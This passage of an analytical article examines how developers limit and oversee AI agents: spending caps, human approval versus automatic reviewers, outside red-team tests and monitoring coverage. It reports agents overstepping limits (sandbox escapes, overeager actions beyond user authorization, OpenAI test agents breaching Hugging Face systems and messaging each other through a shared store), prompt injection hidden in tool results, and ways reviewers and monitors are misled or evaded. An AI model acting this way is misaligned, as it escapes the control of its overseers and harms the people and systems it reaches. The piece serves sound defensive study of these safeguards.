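Anthropic also found that well-established isolation software held up, while the flaws were in components it had built itself. Developers can reduce the risk by using standard tools where possible and testing custom parts most thoroughly.

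A cap also limits damage only if the agent stays inside its boundary. In *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026) report that recent Claude models reached outside deliberately weakened sandboxes in a fifth to a third of cases, though they went on to misbehave far less often than earlier models did.

### Lower odds of failure, greater possible damage

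In a May 2026 article, Anthropic argues that training and safeguards have steadily reduced the chance that an agent fails, while greater capability and access have increased the damage it could do. By then, the company routinely gave Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which it would have refused to do a year earlier. It also argues that as agents take on the work of a person or a whole team, the benefits lost by not deploying them weigh heavily in favor of deployment, as long as developers can make the products safe.

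A falling chance of failure doesn't necessarily make up for growing damage. If the chance drops to a tenth while the damage grows a hundredfold, the expected loss is ten times larger. Anthropic doesn't measure the two changes on a common scale or estimate what would be lost by waiting, and it profits when customers deploy agents. It also acknowledges that more capable models make fewer obvious mistakes but are better at finding ways around restrictions. The claim is plausible for many uses, but the article doesn't establish it.

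Developers should still count the cost of not deploying. The refund agent saves the illustrative retailer $8,000 a month even if a clerk approves every payment. That saving could justify risking an occasional $5,000 loss, but not one that would bankrupt the company. The argument for deploying is therefore strongest when a cap keeps the worst loss in proportion to the benefit. Consistent with this, Anthropic judged in April 2026 that the blast radius of Claude Mythos Preview was too large to ship the model, though it expected wider release of similarly capable models to become appropriate as defenses improved.

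### What a cap on refunds covers

Suppose the example retailer's payment software rejects any refund above $200 unless a clerk approves it, and limits the refunds the agent makes without approval to $5,000 a day. These unapproved refunds average about $2,700 a day, so the limit leaves room for busy periods. Even if all of them are wrong, or a thief takes control of the agent, the direct losses from them can't exceed $5,000 a day.

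The payment software has to enforce both limits, and the agent must not be able to change them. If the limits were only in the agent's instructions, whatever caused it to make a wrong payment might also cause it to ignore them.

The total loss depends on how quickly someone notices. If the agent issued $5,000 in wrong refunds every day until the bookkeeper's ten-day check, the refunds would total $50,000. The retailer could cancel only those from the last five days, so it would lose $25,000.

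The cap has almost no effect on routine errors. At an error rate of 1%, the agent would wrongly pay about $800 a month in small refunds, far too little to trigger the cap. An agent that lost $5,000 every day would cost $150,000 over 30 days, compared with $10,000 a month for having staff handle every request. The retailer can therefore start a trial without knowing the error rate precisely, but needs to know it to decide whether to keep the agent.

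Several losses fall outside the cap:

- **Leaked data.** One email that discloses another customer's details costs $10,000, twice the daily limit.
- **Store credits.** The agent issues these with a separate tool, which needs its own limit.
- **Wrongly refused refunds.** These hurt honest customers, but no money leaves the account.
- **Delays.** If a fault or a thief uses up the day's $5,000, everyone else has to wait.
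- **Cleaning up.** Staff have to investigate, answer complaints and win back customers' trust.

Limiting the agent's access could prevent the leaks, which a spending limit would not. The retailer could give the agent a credential that opens only the current customer's orders and have ordinary software fill in the address on file. The agent then couldn't look up another customer's details. The clerk who reads its 200 unusual replies each month could concentrate on other mistakes, such as promising a refund the customer isn't owed.

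## Comparing human approval with automatic review

Human approval is useful only if people read what they approve, whether they are clerks checking a refund agent's emails or programmers checking a coding agent's commands. The companies that sell coding agents now argue that many programmers don't read the commands. They say people approve almost everything, so removing the approval step would lose little, and a separate model that checks each action would catch more problems.

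The dispute is about c, the term in the expected-loss formula for the chance that someone or something stops or undoes a harmful action in time. A reviewer can catch every dangerous action by blocking everything, so a higher c doesn't by itself make a reviewer the better choice.

### What approval rates show

Claude Code's users rarely refuse a permission prompt. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that they accepted 93% of prompts, and in August put the figure at 97%. But when Claude presents a plan for approval, users reject it 39% of the time. Some of them probably want a different design, but they are evidently reading the plans.

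Many users also arrange to see fewer prompts. By June, nearly half of active command-line users had an allow rule for shell commands, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Sixty-two percent of users had used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. At OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of internal users let Codex run any command beginning with "python" outside the sandbox. One user's settings always allowed a command that starts another copy of Codex with its safeguards off.

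A careful reviewer can also have a high approval rate. If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of prompts, and someone who approves 97% is refusing too many. OpenAI's automatic reviewer approves about 99% of the requests it receives, which is more than Claude Code's users do. The important figure is the miss rate, the share of dangerous actions a reviewer lets through. Measuring it requires testing reviewers on actions known to be dangerous, because approval rates don't reveal it.

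### The experiment with 1,053 testers

In an experiment published in August 2026, Anthropic tested whether people would approve a clearly dangerous command. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a specially built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving the command did no damage.

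The testers caught the dangerous command 13.6% of the time, while auto mode, Claude Code's automatic reviewer, blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic gives enough detail to calculate how often the testers and auto mode agreed.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

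A second check by people who review like these testers would add almost nothing. The testers rejected only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, so requiring both approvals would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The testers also blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Developers call this decline approval fatigue, meaning that people who answer many prompts stop paying attention to them.

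Fatigue explains only part of the result, however, because the testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. They may have been in a hurry, or not understood the commands, or assumed that nothing in a test environment could do much harm. The decline may also have a cause other than fatigue. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when the dangerous prompt appeared, and people who got through 50 prompts may have clicked faster from the start.

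### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also examined real work, using the flagged Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that it had scored on its severity scale. All came from accounts that had agreed to share their data. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested and that scored at least 7 out of 10 for severity. The figure was 2.4% in auto mode, which also had a lower rate at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

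These users had their own projects at stake, which makes the comparison more realistic than the experiment. But they chose their own settings, and those who kept manual approval may have been working on riskier systems. Some of them may also have had broad allow rules, which could have let a harmful command run without anyone seeing a prompt.

The percentages also depend on how often sessions were flagged, which Anthropic doesn't report. If its safety systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, serious harm would have been found in 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all auto mode sessions, and manual approval would look slightly safer. These flagging rates are hypothetical, and the real ones could just as well widen auto mode's lead.

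### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

Auto mode sorts actions into three tiers, and only the third goes to the reviewer. Read-only tools and edits inside the project run without review, as do calls that match a user's narrow allow rules. Auto mode ignores allow rules broad enough to let the agent run any code, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip review.

Anthropic splits the automatic review into two stages. First, a model gives a quick one-word verdict, with instructions to err on the side of blocking. Most actions pass and run immediately. If the verdict is to block, the model reviews the same material again, reasoning step by step, and can reverse the verdict. At each stage, it compares the action with a list of block rules, then permitted exceptions, then what the user asked for.

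Anthropic published results for both stages in March 2026.

| | False alarms on 10,000 real actions | Misses on 52 real overeager actions | Misses on 1,000 synthetic data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Quick check, then reasoning | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage reduces false alarms from about 850 to 40 per 10,000 harmless actions, but more than doubles the miss rate. That is a sensible trade-off for a coding agent, because programmers might well go back to bypass mode if one in 12 harmless actions were blocked. A developer whose agent takes few but high-stakes actions could reasonably choose the stricter setting.

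#### What the reviewer reads

The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's own explanations or the results its tools return. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent can't talk the reviewer into allowing an action, for example by claiming that the user had implicitly approved it. It removes tool results because attackers can hide instructions in them. If a web page tells the agent to send a password to some address, the reviewer never reads the page, but it can still tell that the user didn't ask the agent to send the password there.

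When Anthropic varied what the automatic reviewer could see, adding the agent's explanations and tool results made the reviewer do worse on the company's test of overeager actions. With only the tool calls, the reviewer missed the fewest overeager actions, but it also blocked actions that users had clearly requested.

With this design, if the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent found the name in a list or made it up.

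The agent, unlike the reviewer, reads tool results, so a separate filter scans them first and adds a warning to anything that looks like prompt injection. To succeed, an attack has to get past this filter, divert the agent, and then produce a tool call that looks harmless to a reviewer that hasn't read the malicious text. The reviewer also checks work that one agent hands to another, because otherwise the receiving agent's instructions would appear to come from the user.

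#### What happens after a block

When the reviewer blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach instead of a way around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. A scripted run stops at that point because there is nobody to ask.

This makes false alarms less disruptive, because a mistaken block usually forces one retry rather than ending the whole task. It also lets users see the reviewer at work. At Gusto, a payroll software company, about 10% of sessions after mid-May 2026 included at least one block, according to Anthropic.

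#### Why it missed 17% of overeager actions

An agent's action is overeager if it is meant to help the user but goes beyond what the user authorized. Anthropic collected a small sample of 52 real examples from its employees' sessions, and the reviewer let about nine through.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. When one user asked Claude to "clean up the PR" (pull request), the reviewer treated this as permission for a force-push, which can overwrite the code's history. In other cases, it treated approval of one action as permission for similar actions later. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

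People have an advantage because whoever wrote "clean up the PR" knows what they meant, whereas any other reviewer has to guess. Some of the 52 examples were in the collection because an employee had refused the action, so people use that advantage at least sometimes.

The 17% figure isn't directly comparable with the 11% of commands that auto mode missed in the August experiment. Those commands were clearly dangerous, while many overeager actions look like ordinary problem-solving. The August result therefore doesn't show that the reviewer had improved.

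### How OpenAI's Auto-review decides

OpenAI released its own automatic reviewer, Auto-review, in April 2026. It reviews only requests to cross a boundary, such as leaving the sandbox or visiting a new website. In Trębacz and colleagues' illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions, it reviewed 720 requests, approving 713 and denying 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

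The reviewer is a second Codex agent that only has to decide whether an action should run. Trębacz and colleagues argue for keeping this role separate from the main agent's because the main agent is trained to finish the task, which gives it a reason to treat an approval requirement as an obstacle.

Unlike auto mode's reviewer, Codex's reviewer reads the agent's visible messages and the results of its tool calls. It can therefore check, for example, whether "job abc123" appeared in a list the agent had read. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, it can also look things up without changing anything, though it rarely does. However, this access means that text written by an attacker can reach the reviewer as well as the agent. Anthropic's tests supported leaving out the messages and tool results, but they used Anthropic's own model and cases, so they don't show which design is better for Codex.

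After a denial, Codex has to find a materially safer alternative or ask the user. Three denials in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews, end the agent's turn. A user who disagrees with a denial can approve that exact action for one retry. The reviewer examines the retry too, and can refuse it again if the company's policy doesn't let users overrule that kind of denial.

OpenAI reports the reviewer's recall, the share of dangerous actions it denies, which is 100% minus the miss rate.

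| Test | Recall |
|---|---|
| Synthetic overeager actions | 90.3% |
| Synthetic prompt injections that try to run code, steal secrets or upload data | 99.3% |
| The same test with other attacks added, such as destructive deletions | 90.2% |
| The hard version of MonitoringBench, where denying any one action in a sequence counts | 96.1% |

The 99.3% figure is the most favorable of these because it excludes some kinds of attack. Trębacz and colleagues explain that the reviewer mostly allowed the excluded cases because it judged them not serious enough to block, and that researchers often agreed with its decisions.

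They also tested the reviewer on real requests that users had approved, and it approved 99.1% of them. It may have been right not to approve a few of the other 0.9%, because people who approve requests without reading them will have let some dangerous ones through.

OpenAI reports that its testers found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands, and the company doesn't expect reviewers of this kind ever to provide firm guarantees. Auto-review also isn't meant to stop a model that deliberately hides its intentions, because such a model could write a request that looks harmless or do damage inside the sandbox.

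### Tests by outsiders

Anthropic worked with two outside companies on tests of auto mode, and academic researchers have run less flattering tests of their own.

#### Apollo Research

Apollo Research, a British AI safety startup, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. It showed Anthropic a set of attacks that had succeeded, and Anthropic strengthened the automatic reviewer, mainly by giving it more information about the systems it was protecting. Apollo then tested the new version on attacks that Anthropic never had access to. The new version caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those that the old one had caught.

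The improvement on unseen attacks is good evidence that Anthropic did more than fix specific weaknesses. The overall miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, but the 7% includes attacks that Anthropic had seen, so the rate on new ones may be somewhat higher. Neither figure is an estimate of how often auto mode misses dangerous actions in ordinary use, because Apollo designed the attacks to find auto mode's weaknesses.

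#### Trajectory Labs

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection. In July 2026, Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios ten times each against several models, with and without automatic review.

| Model and setting | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Claude models in bypass mode, on average | 0.09% |
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in auto mode | None |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with full access | 19.03% |
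| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with Auto-review | 5.83% |

Auto mode's strong result is weak evidence for the quality of its reviewer, because the Claude models resisted nearly every attack without one. Auto-review faced more attacks that would otherwise have worked, and it prevented about two-thirds of them. The test is therefore better evidence that Claude was hard to hijack than that Anthropic's reviewer was better than OpenAI's.

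Trajectory Labs had developed the attacks against an older Claude model and didn't adapt them to the models it tested, though a determined attacker would. It also left out the protections that both companies build into their browser tools, and OpenAI had updated Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the results. Willison, who had predicted a 2026 disaster involving coding agents, wrote that he would love to believe Anthropic had solved the problem but wanted more independent confirmation. He suggested trying a malicious software package whose instructions for running its tests contain the attack.

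#### Ambiguous requests

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the worst result for auto mode, which missed 81.0% of the dangerous actions in an April test on 128 deliberately ambiguous requests. Each request made the user's goal clear but didn't specify which resources the agent should touch or how much risk it could take.

Part of the reason is that more than a third of the agent's actions were edits to project files, which auto mode doesn't review. But even among the 160 actions it did review, it missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones, so it was slightly more likely to block a harmless action than a dangerous one.

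Ji and colleagues say their figures don't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because they tested a very different kind of work. Anthropic has also changed the reviewer since April. Still, the result fits Anthropic's explanation of the reviewer's misses, which is that it has most trouble deciding what the user agreed to. A team whose requests are often vague should expect a higher miss rate than Anthropic published.

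#### Harm hidden inside tools

Some commands look harmless because the harmful instructions are in a file they run. For example, a programmer might ask an agent to remove temporary files and rebuild a project, and the agent would run `make clean && make`. This command follows instructions stored in the project, which might delete only temporary files but could also delete the source code.

In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built 102 tasks with harm hidden in this way, each paired with a harmless version that used an identical command. Without any approval step, 71.6% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, compared with 62.7% under auto mode. The share fell to 6.9% when they replaced auto mode's reviewer with their own system, Caper, which runs each command in a sandbox, lists what it changed, and undoes the changes if a reviewer model objects.

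The gap was smaller on 682 more varied tasks, where harm occurred in 19.7% of them without approval, 14.8% with auto mode and 10.0% with Caper instead. The researchers used a Chinese model as the agent and an OpenAI model as auto mode's reviewer, so they tested Anthropic's design without the models its customers use.

The researchers attribute the failures of text-only reviewers to their inability to see what a command will do, not to leniency. Making such a reviewer stricter mostly adds false alarms. When the researchers gave their own reviewer the full conversation but no list of effects, it blocked 61.8% of the harmless versions. A person who reads only the prompt can't see those effects either, so a better approval screen would help both.

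A trial run isn't possible for every action. Software can preview a deletion in a copy of the project, but it can't test how a customer will respond to an email without sending it.

### How fair the comparison is

The experiment with 1,053 testers is the best direct evidence that automatic review catches more than people do. However, it has several weaknesses, most of which bias the results in favor of auto mode.

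The testers were contractors in a test environment and didn't own the code, so they had less reason to stop a command to delete a database than someone whose own database was at risk. They knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual, but they probably still worried less about an empty database than they would have about a real one.

Anthropic also doesn't report false alarms from the experiment, for either the testers or auto mode. The 0.4% rate comes from a different test on different actions. Nor does Anthropic explain how it chose the dangerous commands. If they came from the categories that auto mode's rules already name, the test was easier for auto mode than real work would be.

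The choice of baseline matters most when comparing human approval with automatic review. Anthropic compared auto mode with how people typically behave, which is appropriate for choosing a default for millions of users but not for a team that reviews carefully. Anthropic acknowledged in March that switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully checks every action.

Few people can stay that careful, though. Suppose a good reviewer catches 95% of dangerous commands when concentrating (an invented figure) and 13.6% when clicking through. To match auto mode's 89%, they would have to concentrate on about 93% of prompts. This suggests that someone who reviews attentively only in the morning would catch fewer dangerous commands than auto mode.

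Anthropic sells the product, designed the experiment, and commissioned or took part in the two favorable outside tests. That interest doesn't make the figures wrong, and the company also published unflattering ones, including the 17%. But the academic tests, which nobody at Anthropic designed, found much smaller benefits. Those tests used unusually hard cases, so the benefit for ordinary work is probably somewhere between the two sets of results.

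Both companies warn against relying on their reviewers where mistakes could do serious harm. Anthropic describes auto mode as "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure", and in August it still recommended that users personally review high-stakes changes to production systems. Anthropic had just found that people catch one dangerous command in seven. Its advice is still consistent with that finding if people check a single production change more carefully than they answer their fiftieth prompt. That is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it.

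### Fewer, better-placed approvals

Developers can let an automatic reviewer handle routine actions and ask people to approve only a few important ones. Anthropic's Claude Code applies deny rules and ask rules before the automatic reviewer evaluates an action, so a team can require a person's approval for every deployment, even those the reviewer would have allowed.

Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving company, who uses auto mode for long research tasks but switches back to interactive mode when Claude reviews colleagues' code, so that he can check each review before it goes out. Nuro's engineers also block the most dangerous commands outright, such as those that delete a folder and everything in it.

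The 39% rejection rate for plans suggests that people engage with larger questions, but a later study gives reason to doubt that they judge those questions independently.

#### Experts who followed the agent

Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (October 2026) described a randomized trial with 50 professional analysts. The analysts used Claude Code to evaluate an advisory program for a fictional farming cooperative and recommend whether to expand or end it. The work took about an hour, according to a German news report, KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026).

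During their work, the analysts faced four decisions that each had two defensible answers, such as whether to measure a farm's success by its crop per hectare or per dollar spent. A secret coin flip determined which answer the agent would favor, and the agent made the best honest case for it. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin report in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?* that the analysts chose the agent's answer 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the agent had no influence.

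Most of them remembered their decisions accurately, and more than half considered the final recommendation more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent. Asking reviewers whether they exercised independent judgment is therefore unlikely to reveal whether they did.

The study has limits as evidence about approval. Both answers were reasonable, so analysts who accepted the agent's advice made no mistake, and the results don't show whether they would have accepted something dangerous. The agent's preference about the final recommendation had a smaller effect, 17 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started.

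The study still weakens the case for relying on plan approval. Someone who approves a plan after reading the agent's argument for it may be exercising little judgment of their own. Developers could ask the person to decide before seeing the agent's recommendation. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) suggests a gentler option: instructing the agent to point out its choices and explain why a competent analyst might choose differently.

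#### Choosing a reviewer for refunds

In the original illustrative case, having a clerk check all 2,000 refund requests costs $2,000 a month and prevents $360 in wrong refunds, assuming the clerk catches 60% of them before payment. At the 13.6% catch rate of Anthropic's testers, the clerk would prevent only about $82.

Suppose the retailer instead has an automatic reviewer examine every refund. It flags 80% of the wrong ones and 2% of the correct ones, or 16 wrong refunds and about 40 correct ones a month. A clerk can check those 56 for $56. If the clerk recognizes all 16, four wrong refunds go out. The bookkeeper recovers half of that money, so the expected loss falls from $600 to $120.

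The clerk also has a reason to look closely now, because more than a quarter of the refunds they see are wrong, compared with one in 100 before. The retailer could help by showing them the order and the customer's photo before showing the agent's proposed amount.

But if the clerk also approves these cases out of habit, and again catches only 13.6%, the expected loss is about $535 and the automatic reviewer makes very little difference. The retailer can check whether this is happening by occasionally adding a refund it knows to be wrong, with payment disabled, and recording whether the clerk rejects it.

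## Monitoring an agent that no longer asks

Developers who remove approval steps usually argue that people still oversee the agent because people can stop it when something goes wrong. Anthropic describes effective oversight as "being in a position to intervene when it matters". It advises against rules that require people to approve every action because it expects such rules to cause friction without necessarily making agents safer.

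A driving instructor similarly watches the road with a foot near a second brake pedal instead of approving each turn of the wheel. Approving each step also becomes less practical as tasks get longer. In Anthropic's sample of its customers' agents, people appeared to be involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler.

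But the pedal prevents a crash only if the instructor is looking, recognizes the danger and brakes soon enough. Someone who supervises an agent likewise has to be watching, recognize the problem and intervene in time.

### Seen, recognized and answered in time

Monitoring coverage is the share of harmful actions that people or software see, recognize and answer in time to prevent or undo the harm. It is a product of three factors:

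coverage = share seen × chance of recognition × chance of a timely response

Each factor is conditional on the previous step, so the chance of recognition is measured only among harmful actions that a person or system observed. If monitoring is the only safeguard, coverage equals c in the expected-loss formula.

The first factor refers only to harmful actions, not to all activity, which makes it easy to misjudge. In the Codex snapshot that Trębacz and colleagues published, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox, where the automatic reviewer did not check them. The reviewer might still check most of the harmful actions if these usually cross the sandbox boundary. But a monitor that covers 99% of an agent's activity misses every harmful action if they all occur in the other 1%. Trębacz and colleagues say that harm inside the sandbox requires other kinds of monitoring.

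The table applies the breakdown to the illustrative refund agent. As before, the bookkeeper checks every refund and recognizes every wrong one. The agent also writes 200 unusual emails each month. Suppose the retailer replaces the clerk who reads those drafts with a monitoring model that recognizes 90% of leaks.

| What the retailer monitors | Seen | Recognized | Answered in time | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
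| Refunds, checked every ten days | 100% | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Refunds, checked every five days | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Emails that go out immediately | 100% | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Emails held for 30 minutes before sending | 100% | 90% | 80% | 72% |

The monitor is equally good in both email rows. But when emails go out immediately, its alerts arrive after the leak, so a better monitor wouldn't help. Holding each email for half an hour gives staff a chance to cancel it.

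Coverage can't exceed its lowest factor. If staff answered only 5% of alerts in time, expanding the monitor from 60% of the emails to all of them would raise coverage from 2.7% to 4.5%, assuming leaks are spread evenly.

The factors also affect each other. The retailer expects only one leak every ten months. If the monitor flags 5% of harmless emails, staff will see about ten false alarms a month, or roughly 110 for every real leak it flags. Staff who have dismissed that many alerts may not open the next one within half an hour.

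### Watching the agent live

The simplest monitor is the user. Anthropic found that people with around 10 sessions of Claude Code interrupted it in about 5% of turns, while more experienced users did so in about 9%. Experienced users also approve fewer actions by hand, so Anthropic interprets the difference as a shift from checking each step to stepping in when needed.

That is plausible, but the increase in interruptions doesn't show that experienced users supervise more. New users can refuse an action at a permission prompt, so they have less need to interrupt. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more human input.

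The interruption rate also doesn't show whether people intervene at the right moments. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 turns, ten of which include a harmful action, and the user interrupts 90 turns. The interruption rate is 9% whether those 90 include all ten harmful turns or none.

Users seem to interrupt an agent mostly to steer its work. Anthropic had Claude classify a sample of 500,000 interruptions. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users had enough help to continue alone, wanted to do the next step themselves or had changed their minds about what they wanted. Some of the corrections may have prevented harm, but Anthropic didn't list preventing harm among the common reasons.

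Claude Code also stops by itself to ask questions, more often than people interrupt it. It asks more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic considers this a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty, and recommends that other developers train their models to ask too.

In 35% of these stops, Claude offered a choice between approaches, in 21% it was gathering diagnostic information or test results, and in only 11% it was seeking approval or confirmation before acting. Anthropic cautions that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that product features such as planning mode may affect how often it asks.

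There is no figure for how often Claude carried on when it should have asked. A developer could estimate this by giving the agent tasks that each contain a decision it shouldn't make alone, then counting how often it acts without asking. Adding tasks with no such decision would reveal unnecessary questions, and so identify an agent that does well on the first set only because it asks about everything.

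How well live monitoring works also depends on the person watching and the task. Anthropic expects it to become much less effective as people run several agents at once. Nobody watches an agent that works overnight. In fields other than software, checking an agent's work may take as much expertise as doing it.

### Alerts from a monitoring model

A monitoring model can follow many agents at all hours and alert someone when an action looks wrong. Unlike the automatic reviewers that approve actions in advance, it usually runs while the agent acts. This saves time, but the agent may finish a harmful action before the alert arrives.

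OpenAI runs a system of this kind for companies that build agents on its models. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* explains that it checks whether an agent is interpreting its instructions properly when it handles sensitive data or makes destructive changes. For the models it covers, the protection depends on how the developer's software connects to them:

- **Responses API, with OpenAI's tools for continuing a conversation:** OpenAI monitors the requests and can block the conversation from continuing.
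- **Responses API, without those tools:** OpenAI monitors the requests and can send alerts, but doesn't stop the agent automatically.
- **Chat Completions API:** this system doesn't cover the requests, though other safety checks apply.

Whether this monitor can observe the agent at all depends on the interface, which the developer may have chosen years ago for unrelated reasons. If the monitor only sends alerts, it adds no coverage unless the developer reads them and responds.

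OpenAI warns that even an automatic stop may come after the action has finished, and that stopping an agent doesn't undo what it has done. An alert can show that OpenAI has registered a block, but it doesn't confirm that the agent stopped, so developers have to check their own systems. OpenAI also tells developers to keep human approval for consequential actions. False alarms can be disruptive, because there is no general way to resume a stopped conversation.

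For long sessions inside the company, OpenAI uses a monitor that can pause the agent and alert its user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false. The user doesn't need to react quickly, since the paused agent can do no further harm. OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of internal situations where a model had previously taken misaligned actions. The safeguards caught considerably more of these actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be low-severity. This is encouraging, but the test covered only problems OpenAI already knew about, and new kinds of problem may be harder to recognize.

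Problems may become harder to recognize in general. *Technical primer* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), cautions that many monitoring techniques are new and their limits poorly understood. Many monitors read the reasoning a model writes down as it works, and that reasoning is becoming a less dependable check. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), citing *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), reports that several of the properties monitors rely on are weakening, some faster than its researchers expected.

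### How OpenAI monitors its own agents

OpenAI monitors its employees' use of Codex with ordinary security software and the agent's own logs. The security software might report that a program started or a file changed, but not why. The logs add the user's request, the approval decisions, the results of each tool call and any blocked network connections. An AI system examines this material, and OpenAI's security team reviews the analysis to separate expected behavior and harmless mistakes from cases that need a response. The company's description of this process gives no figures for alerts, missed incidents or response times.

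In *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, an article for the AI evaluation group METR, Rein (2026) cites a case in which an OpenAI agent contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system flagged the behavior within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The run ended two and a half hours after that. Staff may have had reasons to let it continue, but an agent that acts every ten seconds could take 900 more actions in that time. Faster detection would have made little difference to the total number of actions.

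The other incident was much more serious. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into systems belonging to the AI company Hugging Face during internal tests of their hacking abilities. The tests ran without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, so the incident doesn't show how well those safeguards work. But OpenAI's technical report shows how all three parts of monitoring coverage can fail.

#### Seeing the activity

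OpenAI already had models that monitored agents' reasoning and actions, but it had concentrated them on internal coding work. They covered that work well but gave little protection in research runs like these.

#### Recognizing the danger

On June 27, a security tool detected agents scanning the research network. Staff found that the agents were using a shared software store to pass messages and reach other systems, but the on-call responders advised that the run didn't need to stop. After a second alert on July 5, staff discovered that agents had gained administrator access to the store. Staff took the store offline, fixed the weaknesses they had found and resumed the hacking tests on July 7. The leaders responsible for detecting incidents didn't yet understand how significant the agents' messages were.

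#### Responding in time

The agents reached the internet on July 8 and compromised parts of Hugging Face's live systems between July 11 and 13. The alert that led OpenAI to stop the tests came on July 19, six days after the breach ended and three days after Hugging Face disclosed it publicly.

#### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI has since extended its monitoring of models' reasoning to more of its research, and aims to cover every workload where a model has tools. It wants alerts to reach staff within 30 minutes of the system detecting something concerning, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also working on software that would end a test automatically if nobody answered the page.

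OpenAI says the new monitors would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. That may be true, but OpenAI improved its detection of this kind of behavior after studying the incident. A page alone also wouldn't have been enough, since staff had examined the June alert and let the run continue. The pause rule may matter more than the better monitors, because staff who are uncertain must now stop the activity.

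The two targets together allow about an hour between detection and a pause. An hour would have been quick enough to stop a break-in that developed over several days, but it is far too slow to stop an agent from sending an email or deleting a backup. For actions like these, a developer still needs a delay, an approval step or a technical limit.

### The blind spot that isolation creates

Restricting an agent's access may also make the agent harder to monitor. Many companies install endpoint detection software, which watches employees' computers for suspicious activity. When companies were evaluating Claude Cowork, their security teams asked Anthropic why this software couldn't monitor activity inside the agent's virtual machine. The isolation that confines the agent's code also keeps the security software out, so the virtual machine appears to it as a single closed program.

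Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterward, but acknowledges that this "is not the same as live monitoring". In the expected-loss formula, isolation lowers s by limiting the damage, but it can also lower c by delaying the discovery of harmful actions. This tradeoff is often worthwhile because a monitor may miss an attack that a boundary would contain. It is less worthwhile if the agent can change important files in the folders it is allowed to use. A developer who wants both protections could run a monitor inside the virtual machine and have it send alerts out immediately.

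Tripwires can also help, because developers can use them without knowing much about what the agent is doing. After an exercise in which Claude Code leaked credentials, an Anthropic employee shared the malicious instructions in the company's chat system, where some internal agents could read them. Staff added distinctive text to the conversation so they would notice if an agent picked it up. The example retailer could create a fake customer account with no orders. The agent would have no legitimate reason to open that account, so any attempt would warrant an immediate alert.

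### Auditing the logs

Audits examine an agent's work after the fact, so they can't prevent an irreversible action. They can expose a fault before it causes more harm and lead to a recovery if there is still time to undo the action.

A log doesn't always contain evidence of an agent's mistake. Anthropic notes that if hidden instructions lead an agent to send out private data, the log may show only a successful, authorized call. Anthropic therefore prefers to inspect the material a tool returns before the agent reads it, even though this takes time. Similarly, if an agent refunds a customer for a parcel that wasn't damaged, the log might show a real order, the correct card and an amount within the limit. An auditor would need the customer's photo to find the mistake.

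The records also have to be trustworthy. Rein recommends protecting the systems that record and display agents' activity as critical security infrastructure. At a minimum, the refund agent shouldn't be able to edit or delete its own logs.

#### What a 5% audit finds

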